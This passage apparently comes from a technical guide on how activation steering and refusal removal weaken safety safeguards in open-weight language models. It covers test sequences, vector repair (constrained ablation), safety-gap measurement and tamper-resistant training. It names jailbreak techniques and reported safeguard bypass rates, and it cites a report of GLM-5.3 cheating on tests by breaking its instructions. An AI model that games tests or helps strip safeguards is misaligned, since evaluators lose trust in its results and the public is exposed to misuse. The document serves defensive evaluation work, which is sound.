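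This probably happens because safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Once a model has written "I cannot", it tends to keep refusing, but a JSON reply opens with a bracket instead. When Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models token by token, they found the largest differences in the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests.

Choosing a vector with a harmless meaning offers little protection against lost refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models with 1,000 random directions and with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. They tested the models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. The unsteered models refused every request. They kept the steering weak enough that Llama 3.1 8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU.

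When steered in a random direction, Llama answered 4.6% of the harmful requests on average, and Qwen2.5 7B answered 3.8%. The revised paper gives a range of 1% to 13% across models and prompts (its first version gave 2% to 27%). Llama also averaged 4.6% when steered with sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 1,000 features, 817 led to a harmful answer to at least one request, and 353 to at least five, although a caption in the paper gives the second number as 668.

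Steering with the worst feature, which represents modal verbs of possibility such as "might", made the model give harmful answers to 35 of the 100 requests. Features for "brand identity" and for offering a list of options were also among the most damaging. A reviewer who saw only these labels would have no reason to object to steering with the features.

The experiment used strong steering, adding vectors three quarters as long as the average activation. Weaker steering did less harm. On a single test request, steering with the features led to a harmful answer 1% of the time at this strength and 0.2% at half the average length.

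A feature that broke the refusal of one request usually left most other refusals intact, so a short test can miss the damage. If a vector breaks the refusals of 5 requests out of 100, a tester who tries 10 of the 100 at random has a 58% chance of seeing no failure.

### What overlap with the refusal direction predicts

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict how much a steering vector would weaken a model's refusals. They built vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

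A behaviour's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect jailbreaks. Steering towards sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more effective, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems surprisingly made them less effective.

The angle between the vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. Suppose again that a model refuses whenever an activation's position along the refusal direction, (1, 0), is above 5. An operator adds a style vector, (−0.2, 0.98), which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.2 with the refusal direction. The model would normally refuse a harmful request with the activation (5.5, 1). At a steering strength of 5, the activation becomes (4.5, 5.9). Almost all of the change is in style, but the small part that points away from refusal lowers the position along the refusal direction from 5.5 to 4.5,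 so the model answers.

For each model, Li and colleagues fitted a line that uses this cosine similarity to predict how fast the attack success rate rises with steering strength. Under one simple jailbreak, the line explained at least 85% of the variation on every model except the smallest, where it explained 2%. The lines were steeper for larger models. A 0.1 lower cosine similarity was associated with an extra 19 percentage points of attack success per unit of steering strength on Qwen2.5 32B, compared with less than 4 points on Llama 2 7B. Each line was fitted to only nine vectors, so the exact slopes are uncertain.

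Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, compared their 30 most harmful features with a refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027, which is close to zero. Both findings may be right, because they involve different kinds of vectors. Sycophancy and self-awareness concern how a model treats requests and describes itself, so their vectors could easily overlap with the refusal direction. A feature for modal verbs probably does not, but a large push in almost any direction may disturb the calculations that lead to a refusal.

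The comparison takes almost no computing power, so an operator may as well make it first. A clearly negative cosine similarity is a good reason to reject or repair a vector before running any tests, but a value near zero does not show that the vector is safe.

### Steering against false refusals

The same overlap affects harmless requests. Li and colleagues found that strengthening the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, reduced false refusals in Qwen models, while a vector that points towards refusal sharply increased them. A drop in false refusals after steering may therefore mean that the model has become less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

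Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied the case where an operator wants this drop. They compared five ways of building a vector to reduce false refusals on four models with up to eight billion parameters. In their main experiments, they also tried to protect justified refusals, mostly by including refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behaviour.

One of the five methods, partial orthogonalisation, computes separate directions for false and justified refusals. It subtracts from the false-refusal direction the part shared with the justified-refusal direction, then removes the result from the model's activations. The table shows the method's results before and after steering. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content, and 1 is the safest score.

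| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | MMLU accuracy | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 55% → 54% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 62% → 60% | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 49% → 51% | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 29% → 29% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

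Steering raised safety on plain harmful requests in three of the four models but lowered safety under jailbreaks in all four. An operator who tested only plain requests on one of those three would conclude that steering had made the model both more helpful and safer. The other four methods also reduced safety under jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the method.

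Goyal and Daumé looked at the activations to find out why. A jailbreak makes the activation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. Examples of undisguised harmful requests do little to prevent this, because their activations differ from those of disguised ones.

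The team picked the steering strength that best separated suspicious but harmless requests from plain harmful ones, so this step also left out jailbreaks. Operators could tune on known jailbreaks, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the resulting vector may not work against new ones.

### A test sequence

These results suggest four tests, each of which can miss problems that another would detect. The operator runs each test with and without the vector, keeping the requests and all other settings the same.

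| Test | What to run | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ability | MMLU, GSM8K and samples of the operator's own tasks | Whether the model still refuses harmful requests |
| Plain harmful requests | At least 100, covering every category of concern | Whether refusals hold up under a jailbreak |
| Jailbreaks | The same requests under several fixed templates and at least one automated attack | Whether a new jailbreak would work |
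| False refusals | XSTest and ordinary requests | Whether the model refuses less because it has become less safe |

The ordinary tests are easy to run and can rule out a vector early. One of the methods that Goyal and Daumé tried cut Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%, which is enough to reject it without a jailbreak test. But good scores on these tests are almost no evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests, as the experiment with random directions showed.

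The harmful requests used for testing should cover many categories, because steering can weaken refusals much more in some categories than in others. With random steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of requests for sexual content, so a test set made up mostly of requests for sexual content would have missed the problem.

Each test needs to cover the strength the operator plans to use, at least one below it and at least one above. If the operator sometimes reverses the vector, the test also needs negative strengths, because a vector can weaken refusals in both directions. Li and Kasneci (2026) found this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* Averaged over three behaviours, one automated jailbreak gained 30 points at a strength of +1.5 and 24 points at −1.5.

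Very strong steering can make a model look safe by making its replies incoherent. Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent replies as safe, while Li and colleagues left them out of the total. If a model gives 16 harmful replies, 20 incoherent ones and 64 refusals, the attack success rate is 16% by the first method and 20% by the second. The choice hardly matters when few replies are incoherent, but testers should report the number of incoherent replies separately so that readers can distinguish them from refusals.

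Testers also need to score the whole reply, not just its opening words. Korznikov and colleagues applied the "brand identity" feature to Llama 3.1 8B through Goodfire's public steering service. In some replies, the model said that it would not do what the user asked, or that the text was only fiction, and then complied. A program that searches for refusal phrases would count such replies as refusals.

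Using another model as the judge avoids that mistake but introduces others. When the same team checked 100 replies that its judge had labelled harmful, people agreed with 94 of the labels. This shows roughly how often the judge wrongly labelled a reply harmful, but not how many harmful replies it missed, so an operator should also have people read a sample of the replies labelled safe.

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch. The operator should test it before release, and again whenever the vector, the layer or the strength changes.

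### Removing the harmful component

If a vector fails, the operator can use it at a lower strength or replace it with a written instruction. If neither is good enough, the operator may be able to repair the vector by removing the part that weakens refusals.

The obvious repair is to subtract whatever the vector has in common with the known refusal direction r:

**v′ = v − ⟨v, r⟩r**

In the earlier example, this turns (−0.2, 0.98) into (0, 0.98), and the harmful request stays at 5.5 along the refusal direction. The subtraction works less well on real models. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25% on models above three billion parameters, and by 11% on the smallest.

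They offer two explanations. Wollschläger and colleagues had shown that a model has more than one direction that affects refusal, so a vector can miss the best-known one and still overlap with others. Later layers may also restore what the subtraction removed.

Li and Kasneci, who both worked on that study, kept the formula but stopped assuming that they knew r. Their method, constrained ablation, searches for whichever direction does the most good when removed from a particular vector. After removing it, the method scales the vector back to its original length. (They shorten the method's full name to CAST, but it has nothing to do with the conditional activation steering described earlier.)

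The search has one objective and two constraints:

- **Objective:** make the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered model.
- **First constraint:** keep the effect that the operator wanted from the vector, within a small tolerance ε.
- **Second constraint:** add no false refusals.

To measure refusal, the method uses a short list of words that are common in refusals, such as "cannot". For each of these words, it compares the probability p that the unsteered model gives it with the probability q under the repaired vector:

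refusal loss = sum of p × ln(p/q) over the refusal words

If steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4, the word adds 0.8 × ln 2, or about 0.55, to the total. If the repaired vector instead raises it to 0.9, the word adds about −0.09. The search minimizes the total, so the repaired vector can make the model refuse more reliably than it did without steering. The total covers only the first four tokens of each reply, where refusals usually appear.

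For the first constraint, the method compares all the next-token probabilities under the repaired and original vectors, over the first 16 tokens of replies that should show the intended behaviour. For the second, it checks the refusal words again, this time on 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. The whole search minimises this sum:

refusal loss + a × (change in effect − ε) + b × (added false refusals)

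The search adjusts the weights a and b as it runs. It raises a weight when the direction breaks the corresponding constraint, so that the constraint counts for more in the next steps. Once the constraint is satisfied, the weight falls, which leaves more room to improve refusals. The search starts from a random direction and takes about 90 minutes on one graphics processor for a model of seven or eight billion parameters.

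Li and Kasneci also ran the search on Llama 3.1 8B without one or both constraints. The vector was for corrigibility, which a judge model scored from 0 to 10. All figures are changes from the unsteered model.

| Constraints in the search | Attack success rate | Corrigibility score | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +1.6 points | +1.75 | −1.8 points |
| Intended effect only | +0.2 points | +1.50 | +13.2 points |
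| False refusals only | −0.7 points | −1.34 | +9.8 points |
| Neither | −0.7 points | −4.15 | +50.4 points |

Without constraints, the search stopped harmful answers by making the model refuse more broadly, including about half of the harmless requests. Adding both constraints raised attack success by about two points but kept the model useful. In the third row, false refusals rose by almost ten points even though the search was supposed to prevent any increase, which shows that a constraint holds only approximately.

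An operator still has to choose the tolerance ε. With a power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5 14B, the smallest tolerance kept most of the intended effect (1.52 points on the behaviour scale, compared with 1.64 for the original vector) and left attack success 2.7 points below the unsteered level. A tolerance ten times as large lowered attack success by another 1.3 points but reduced the intended effect to 0.65.

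### How well the repair works

The main experiments covered corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. Li and Kasneci tested each behaviour with plain harmful requests and six jailbreaks, three of which were not used in the search. This gives 21 combinations for each model. The table shows the average and highest attack success rates across these combinations at a steering strength of 1.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: mean | Worst | Qwen2.5 7B: mean | Worst | Qwen2.5 14B: mean | Worst |
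|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.5% | 4.7% | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% |
| Original vector | 12.5% | 51.2% | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 10.8% | 51.4% | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% |
| Constrained ablation | 2.3% | 8.3% | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% |

On Llama, steering added 11.0 points to the mean. Removing the known refusal direction took away only 1.7 of them, while constrained ablation took away 10.2. In the worst case, steering added 46.5 points. Removing the known direction made no real difference, while constrained ablation took away 42.9 points, leaving the model 3.6 points above its level without steering.

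An operator should decide whether to use a vector based on its worst case. An average over jailbreaks assumes that users pick them at random, but someone who wants a harmful answer will try one after another and keep using whichever works. The average also combines three vectors, and an operator may need only one. In the worst case, the steered Llama is less safe than the unsteered Qwen2.5 7B (51.2% compared with 43.5%), even though its mean is lower (12.5% compared with 24.5%).

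Llama's worst result came from the corrigibility vector. An operator might well add this vector hoping to make the model safer, because corrigibility is itself a safety goal. The next table shows how many points the vector added to the attack success rate, before and after repair.

| Type of request | Strength 1: original | Repaired | Strength 1.5: original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | +16.1 | +0.3 | +43.7 | +7.1 |
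| Prefix injection (template) | +14.9 | +1.0 | +47.2 | +12.5 |
| Refusal suppression (template) | +46.5 | +3.6 | +47.7 | +10.8 |
| AIM (template) | +1.5 | 0.0 | +40.2 | 0.0 |
| GCG (automated) | +21.8 | +3.3 | +37.3 | +8.4 |
| AutoDAN (automated) | +33.4 | 0.0 | +51.7 | +5.1 |
| PAIR (automated) | +15.1 | +2.2 | +28.0 | +7.8 |

An operator who tested only the AIM jailbreak at a strength of 1 would have seen an increase of 1.5 points and might have approved the original vector. At a strength of 1.5, the increase for the same jailbreak was 40.2 points. The test sequence therefore needs several jailbreaks as well as several strengths.

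The repair also weakens as steering strength increases. Li and Kasneci report that repaired vectors stay within five points of the unsteered model. This is true on average across the three behaviours, but the corrigibility vector exceeded that limit in six of the seven tests at a strength of 1.5. The search used strengths of only ±0.5 on this model, so an operator who needs stronger steering should probably include higher strengths in the search, and should certainly test them afterwards.

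The repair mostly preserved the vectors' intended effects. After the repair, the change in behaviour averaged 113% of the original on Llama and 105% on Qwen2.5 7B, but 88% on Qwen2.5 14B. On Llama at a strength of 1, false refusals on XSTest were at most 0.2 points above the unsteered level, and up to 3.2 points above it with the vectors reversed.

Other side effects remained after the repair. At a strength of 1, the original vectors lowered Llama's GSM8K score by about six points, and the repaired ones did about the same. Constrained ablation has no objective for mathematics, so there was no reason to expect improvement. A repaired vector should therefore go through all four tests again, including the ones it passed before.

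The repair also does not make an unsafe model safe. On Qwen2.5 7B, it brought the attack success rate well below the unsteered level, but the most effective jailbreak still succeeded 29.5% of the time. Operators should judge that rate by the same standard they would apply to an unsteered model.

### Limits of the repair

Each vector needs its own search. The directions that Li and Kasneci found for different behaviours were related but not the same, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. To test whether one repair could work for all vectors, they averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. The original vector raised the average attack success rate by 10.6 points, and the shared repair reduced that increase to 4.7 points. A repair based on a search for that vector brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

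Removing more directions at once did not help much. With a power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5 7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by a further 1.9 points but lost more than half of the intended effect. Removing four or eight was no safer than removing one.

Li and Kasneci tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on three behaviours, choosing the behaviours that were easiest to steer. They tested three more behaviours on Qwen2.5 7B alone. One was conciseness, a harmless behaviour that an operator might steer for every day. The original vector raised the average attack success rate by 8.0 points, while the repaired vector lowered it to 12.3 points below the unsteered level and kept replies just as short. This is encouraging, but the repair had already worked well on Qwen2.5 7B.

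The experiments did not cover controls that switch steering on for some requests and off for others. Such a control would limit the damage from a faulty vector to the requests that switch steering on, but users may be able to choose those requests. For example, if a JSON vector switches on whenever someone asks for JSON, a person who wants a harmful answer can ask for it in JSON.

Nobody has shown that constrained ablation works on much larger models. The need may be greater there, since Li and colleagues found that overlap with the refusal direction did more damage as Qwen models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. An operator of a larger model can use the same search, but has to test for itself whether the repair worked.

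## Measuring an open-weight model with its refusals removed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its refusals, and so far people have had little trouble doing so. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team from the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 popular open-weight models and could alter every one to get past its safeguards.

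A developer that tests an open-weight model only in the form it ships learns how the model behaves for users who don't modify it. To find out what the model could do for people who remove its refusals, the developer has to test a copy without them before release.

Few published evaluations test an open-weight model with its refusals removed. In mid-2025, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues wrote in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that they knew of no such tests by Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) left the refusals in place when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also calls its figures a lower bound. It covers 27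 models, 23 of them open-weight, and its testers asked each question once, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the model with its safeguards removed and the model as released.

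Measuring it directly would take a set of realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts. The team knew of no such set, and publishing one would be a security risk in itself. They estimated the capability from two separate tests instead:

effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but a model that answers them well probably contains knowledge that would help with a weapon or an attack. The test counts whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would otherwise have refused, so a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests that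 the model complied with, as judged by another model.

As shipped, Llama 3.2 3B got 66% of the biology questions right and complied with 3% of the dangerous biology requests. The product of these two rates is about 0.02. With its refusals removed, the model still got 66% right but complied with 85% of the requests, which raises the product to 0.56. Its safety gap in biology is the difference, 0.54.

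The next table shows the biology results for eight models before and after a weight edit that removed refusals. The products and gaps are calculated from the published rates, so some differ by 0.01 from values calculated from the rounded columns. The last column shows the quality of each model's answers to 100 trivia questions, as a check on general ability.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability | Safety gap | Trivia quality |
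|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 0.01 → 0.38 | 0.36 | 80% → 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% → 66% | 3% → 85% | 0.02 → 0.56 | 0.54 | 89% → 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 | 93% → 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.15 → 0.81 | 0.66 | 97% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.10 | 87% → 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 0.32 → 0.73 | 0.41 | 93% → 93% |
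| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% → 81% | 20% → 100% | 0.16 → 0.81 | 0.65 | 95% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.18 → 0.82 | 0.65 | 97% → 97% |

Accuracy never changed by more than two points. Safety training had made these models less likely to reveal their knowledge but had not removed it.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow, which is true of the overall trend but not of every step. Between the 8B and 70B Llama models, the gap narrowed from 0.73 to 0.66 because the larger model already complied with 18% of the requests before its refusals were removed. In the Qwen family, more than half of the widening came from larger models refusing more often before removal. Capability after removal, by contrast, rose at every step in both families.

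A small gap can therefore mean either that the model contains little dangerous information or that it contains a great deal and already provides it on request. Qwen2.5 1.5B has by far the smallest gap in the table, yet as shipped it was the most dangerous of the eight models by this measure. Developers should publish the figures from before and after removal, not only the difference. The figure after removal matters more for deciding whether to release weights.

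The estimate is also rough because random guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would score 0.25. The raw accuracies therefore understate the ratio of the 70B Llama's knowledge to the 1B model's. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that multiplying the two rates overstates the danger if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP.

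### Damage from the removal

Removing refusals can also damage a model, and the damage can be mistaken for safety, as can damage from very strong steering. The weight edit did little harm to trivia answers, but fine-tuning did more. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell from 93% to 70%, and it complied with only 73% of the dangerous biology requests, compared with 98% after the weight edit. Someone who tried only fine-tuning would have underestimated how much the model could help an attacker.

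Fine-tuning did less damage to larger models. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the study, lost five points of trivia quality, and its effective dangerous capability in biology rose from 0.03 to 0.68. The team failed to make a good copy of that model by editing its weights, so 0.68 may well be too low. A failed attempt to remove a model's refusals is weak evidence that the model is safe, since someone else may have better equipment or more patience.

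Fine-tuning can unintentionally remove a model's refusals. Llama 3.1 8B as released complied with none of the dangerous biology requests, but it complied with 86% of them after fine-tuning on conversations with only safe replies.

Damage is harder to recognise in agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave models tools and 200 harmful prompts, and scored their tool calls instead of the wording of their replies. One altered version of Google's Gemma produced mostly garbled text, and the paper treats its result as a collapse in ability, not a gain in safety. It reports no meaningful refusal rate where more than a quarter of the outputs are garbled, and it also tests whether the altered model can still do harmless tasks.

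### Altered models at work on security tasks

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are old models, and multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows more than what it can do. Current tests of hacking ability have a model work through a task with real software, which requires both willingness and skill.

In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) compared two recent open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with copies that other people had altered to refuse less. The originals and the copies attempted the same 78 tasks from CVE-Bench, which require working attacks on known flaws in web applications, and the same 120 from CyberGym, which require an input that triggers a known flaw in a program.

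The altered DeepSeek model succeeded on three fewer CVE-Bench tasks than the original and two more CyberGym tasks, differences that could easily be due to chance. The two GLM versions tied on CVE-Bench. On CyberGym, the altered GLM succeeded on 36 tasks and the original on 22, a gain of 11.7 percentage points (95% interval: 3.3 to 20.0).

The evidence doesn't support crediting that gain to the missing refusals. Zabihi and Pelaseyed had a model look for refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the unaltered models, and it found none. The excerpts left out much of the text, so the model may have missed some refusals. On the same 120 tasks, a separate set of runs through commercial providers put the original GLM ahead of the altered one, though those runs used different test software and may have used different copies of the models.

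The label on an altered model is also just the name its publisher chose, and the copy may differ from the original in more than its refusals. Any of those differences could cause a gain or loss. A developer who wants to measure the effect of removing refusals should make its own altered copy, so that it knows exactly what changed.

An earlier study, *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026), compared four unaltered models with altered versions on 30 tasks that involved finding flaws in code. According to Zabihi and Pelaseyed, it found large gains in some model families and losses in others. Together, the two studies suggest that removing refusals does not reliably make a model better at security work it was already willing to do. They provide much less evidence about requests that the original model would have refused.

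### GLM-5.3

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the full-sized GLM-5.3 at Anthropic and found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of the model's hacking ability.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main figures from Anthropic's tests. On ExploitBench, a model must turn a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). In a second test, on 100 tasks from other open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored zero on that test.

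At a success rate of 12% per attempt, an attacker who tries ten times would succeed at least once about 73% of the time if every attempt had the same independent chance. The real figure is probably lower, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others and the successes will cluster on the easy ones.

Evaluators also need to check what counts as a success before comparing scores. CAISI ran ExploitBench too, but gave partial credit for steps towards an attack. Under that scoring, Mythos Preview got 57.2% and GLM-5.2 got 21.4%, although GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program in Anthropic's second test. A developer worried about complete attacks should report them separately.

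GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to limit this ability. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Where the bypass rate reached 100%, only the model's capabilities limited the harm it could do. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's restrictions costs about $1,200.

### When a model refuses little to begin with

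Removing refusals may hardly matter for some models. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with uses in both medicine and weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the unmodified model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

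If GLM-5.2 already does everything it is asked on a set of tasks, removing its refusals adds nothing and its safety gap on those tasks is zero. Ordinary ability tests are then enough to estimate what an attacker could do with the model. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and CAISI came to a similar conclusion.

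CAISI's safeguard tests complicate this argument, because GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that CAISI wrote with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them after CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreak often made the answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

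The two sets of results are consistent if GLM-5.2's refusals depend mostly on how a request is worded. Its safety gap would then be close to zero for hacking tasks that look like ordinary security work and much larger for openly malicious ones, and an average over both kinds would be inaccurate for each. The West Point researchers address this by wording each request in three ways: with a harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be a researcher. An evaluator could do the same before and after removing refusals.

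For hacking, the openly malicious requests may matter less, because an attacker can leave out the purpose. This is harder for some biology requests, because the question can reveal the purpose. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. Removing refusals could therefore still increase the risk of misuse in biology, but CAISI's tests could not measure by how much.

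### Novices, further training and cheating

None of these tests measured how much an altered model would help a person with no training. Picking the right answer from four options is easier than writing instructions that someone could follow. CAISI's biology test scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A novice probably would not notice a mistake in a long, confident answer, though an expert might.

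In one of Anthropic's sessions, described by Vonk, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and personally spent less than an hour on it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Such an attack can therefore now take very little of an expert's time. But the researcher knew which target to choose and how to tell a real attack from a broken one, which a novice may not know. In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, an analyst quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that attackers' skill in using AI had not caught up with their ambitions.

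A developer could measure this by giving novices a harmless task that needs similar skills. One group would use the altered model, another the model as shipped, and a third only a search engine. If the first group did no better than the third, a high score on WMDP would be much less alarming.

The published results may also understate what a skilled attacker could get. Removing refusals makes a model comply using the abilities it already has, while further training on a particular subject might improve those abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned for compliance, so it is unsurprising that accuracy did not change, and their study does not show what training on the subject itself would have done. More time could also help, since a real attacker is not bound by the 20 minutes and 100 steps that Zabihi and Pelaseyed allowed for each CyberGym task.

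Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular in which the model broke its instructions. If a model finds the answer somewhere it was told not to look, its score does not show that it could have carried out the attack. Evaluators should therefore read the records of successful runs as closely as those of failed ones, for both the original model and the altered copy, because the altered copy may also be more likely to cheat.

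## Training refusals that are harder to remove

A developer who finds that a model is dangerous without its refusals can try to train refusals that survive tampering. A defence can work well against a weight edit that removes the refusal direction but fail completely against fine-tuning, or the reverse. Calling a model "tamper-resistant" therefore means little unless the developer says which kinds of tampering it tested.

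The defence also has to be in place at the first release, since the developer can't update downloaded copies. Some of the methods below train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The developer has to merge the adapter into the model before release, because an attacker could leave it out if it came as a separate file.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first gives the model ordinary safety training. At each later step, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then changes the original so that the next attacked copy will come out safer. Training minimises this sum:

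a × (harmfulness after the simulated attack) + b × (damage to ordinary ability)

Suppose one weight is 2.0 and the simulated attack raises it to 2.5. TAR calculates that the attacked copy would be safer with this weight 0.1 lower, so it subtracts 0.1 from the original, which becomes 1.9. This treats the attack as a fixed shift of 0.5. The shift would actually change a little when the original weight changes, but calculating this would take far more computing power.

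The second term is included because a useless model can easily be safe after an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with random noise would make the model very tamper-resistant.

The way TAR measures harmfulness affects how long the defence lasts. In experiments on restricting weapons-related knowledge, one version aimed to maximise the attacker's training error. The model learned to produce a huge error for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Another version pushed the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over many words, and this eventually impeded the attacker for the whole simulated run, a difference that a test of only a few steps would not have shown.

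Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, including many not used in training, and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They did not aim to stop other kinds of attack.

A later method, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, the direction of weight change that alters the training error fastest. SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary ones. Each step that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else.

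Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT) simulates an attack that removes the refusal direction, rather than one that fine-tunes the model. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) noticed that several kinds of jailbreak move a request's activation away from refusal. They reasoned that a model that could refuse without the refusal direction would resist all of them. ReFAT therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests with that direction removed from its activations on some training passes. The direction shifts as the model changes, so ReFAT recalculates it every four steps.

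With its refusal direction removed, the original Llama 3 8B answered 53.3% of harmful requests. That figure was 50.8% after ordinary refusal training and 10.4% after ReFAT on the same data. ReFAT lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a point. Some jailbreaks that made the ReFAT model reply in Italian or in slang still worked, probably because Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English requests.

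### Defences against fine-tuning and simpler attacks

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, protected Llama 3.1 8B with TAR and SEAM, then edited the weights to remove refusals, without any fine-tuning. The table shows the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests before and after the edit, and the model's MMLU accuracy before it.

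| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% | 47.4% |

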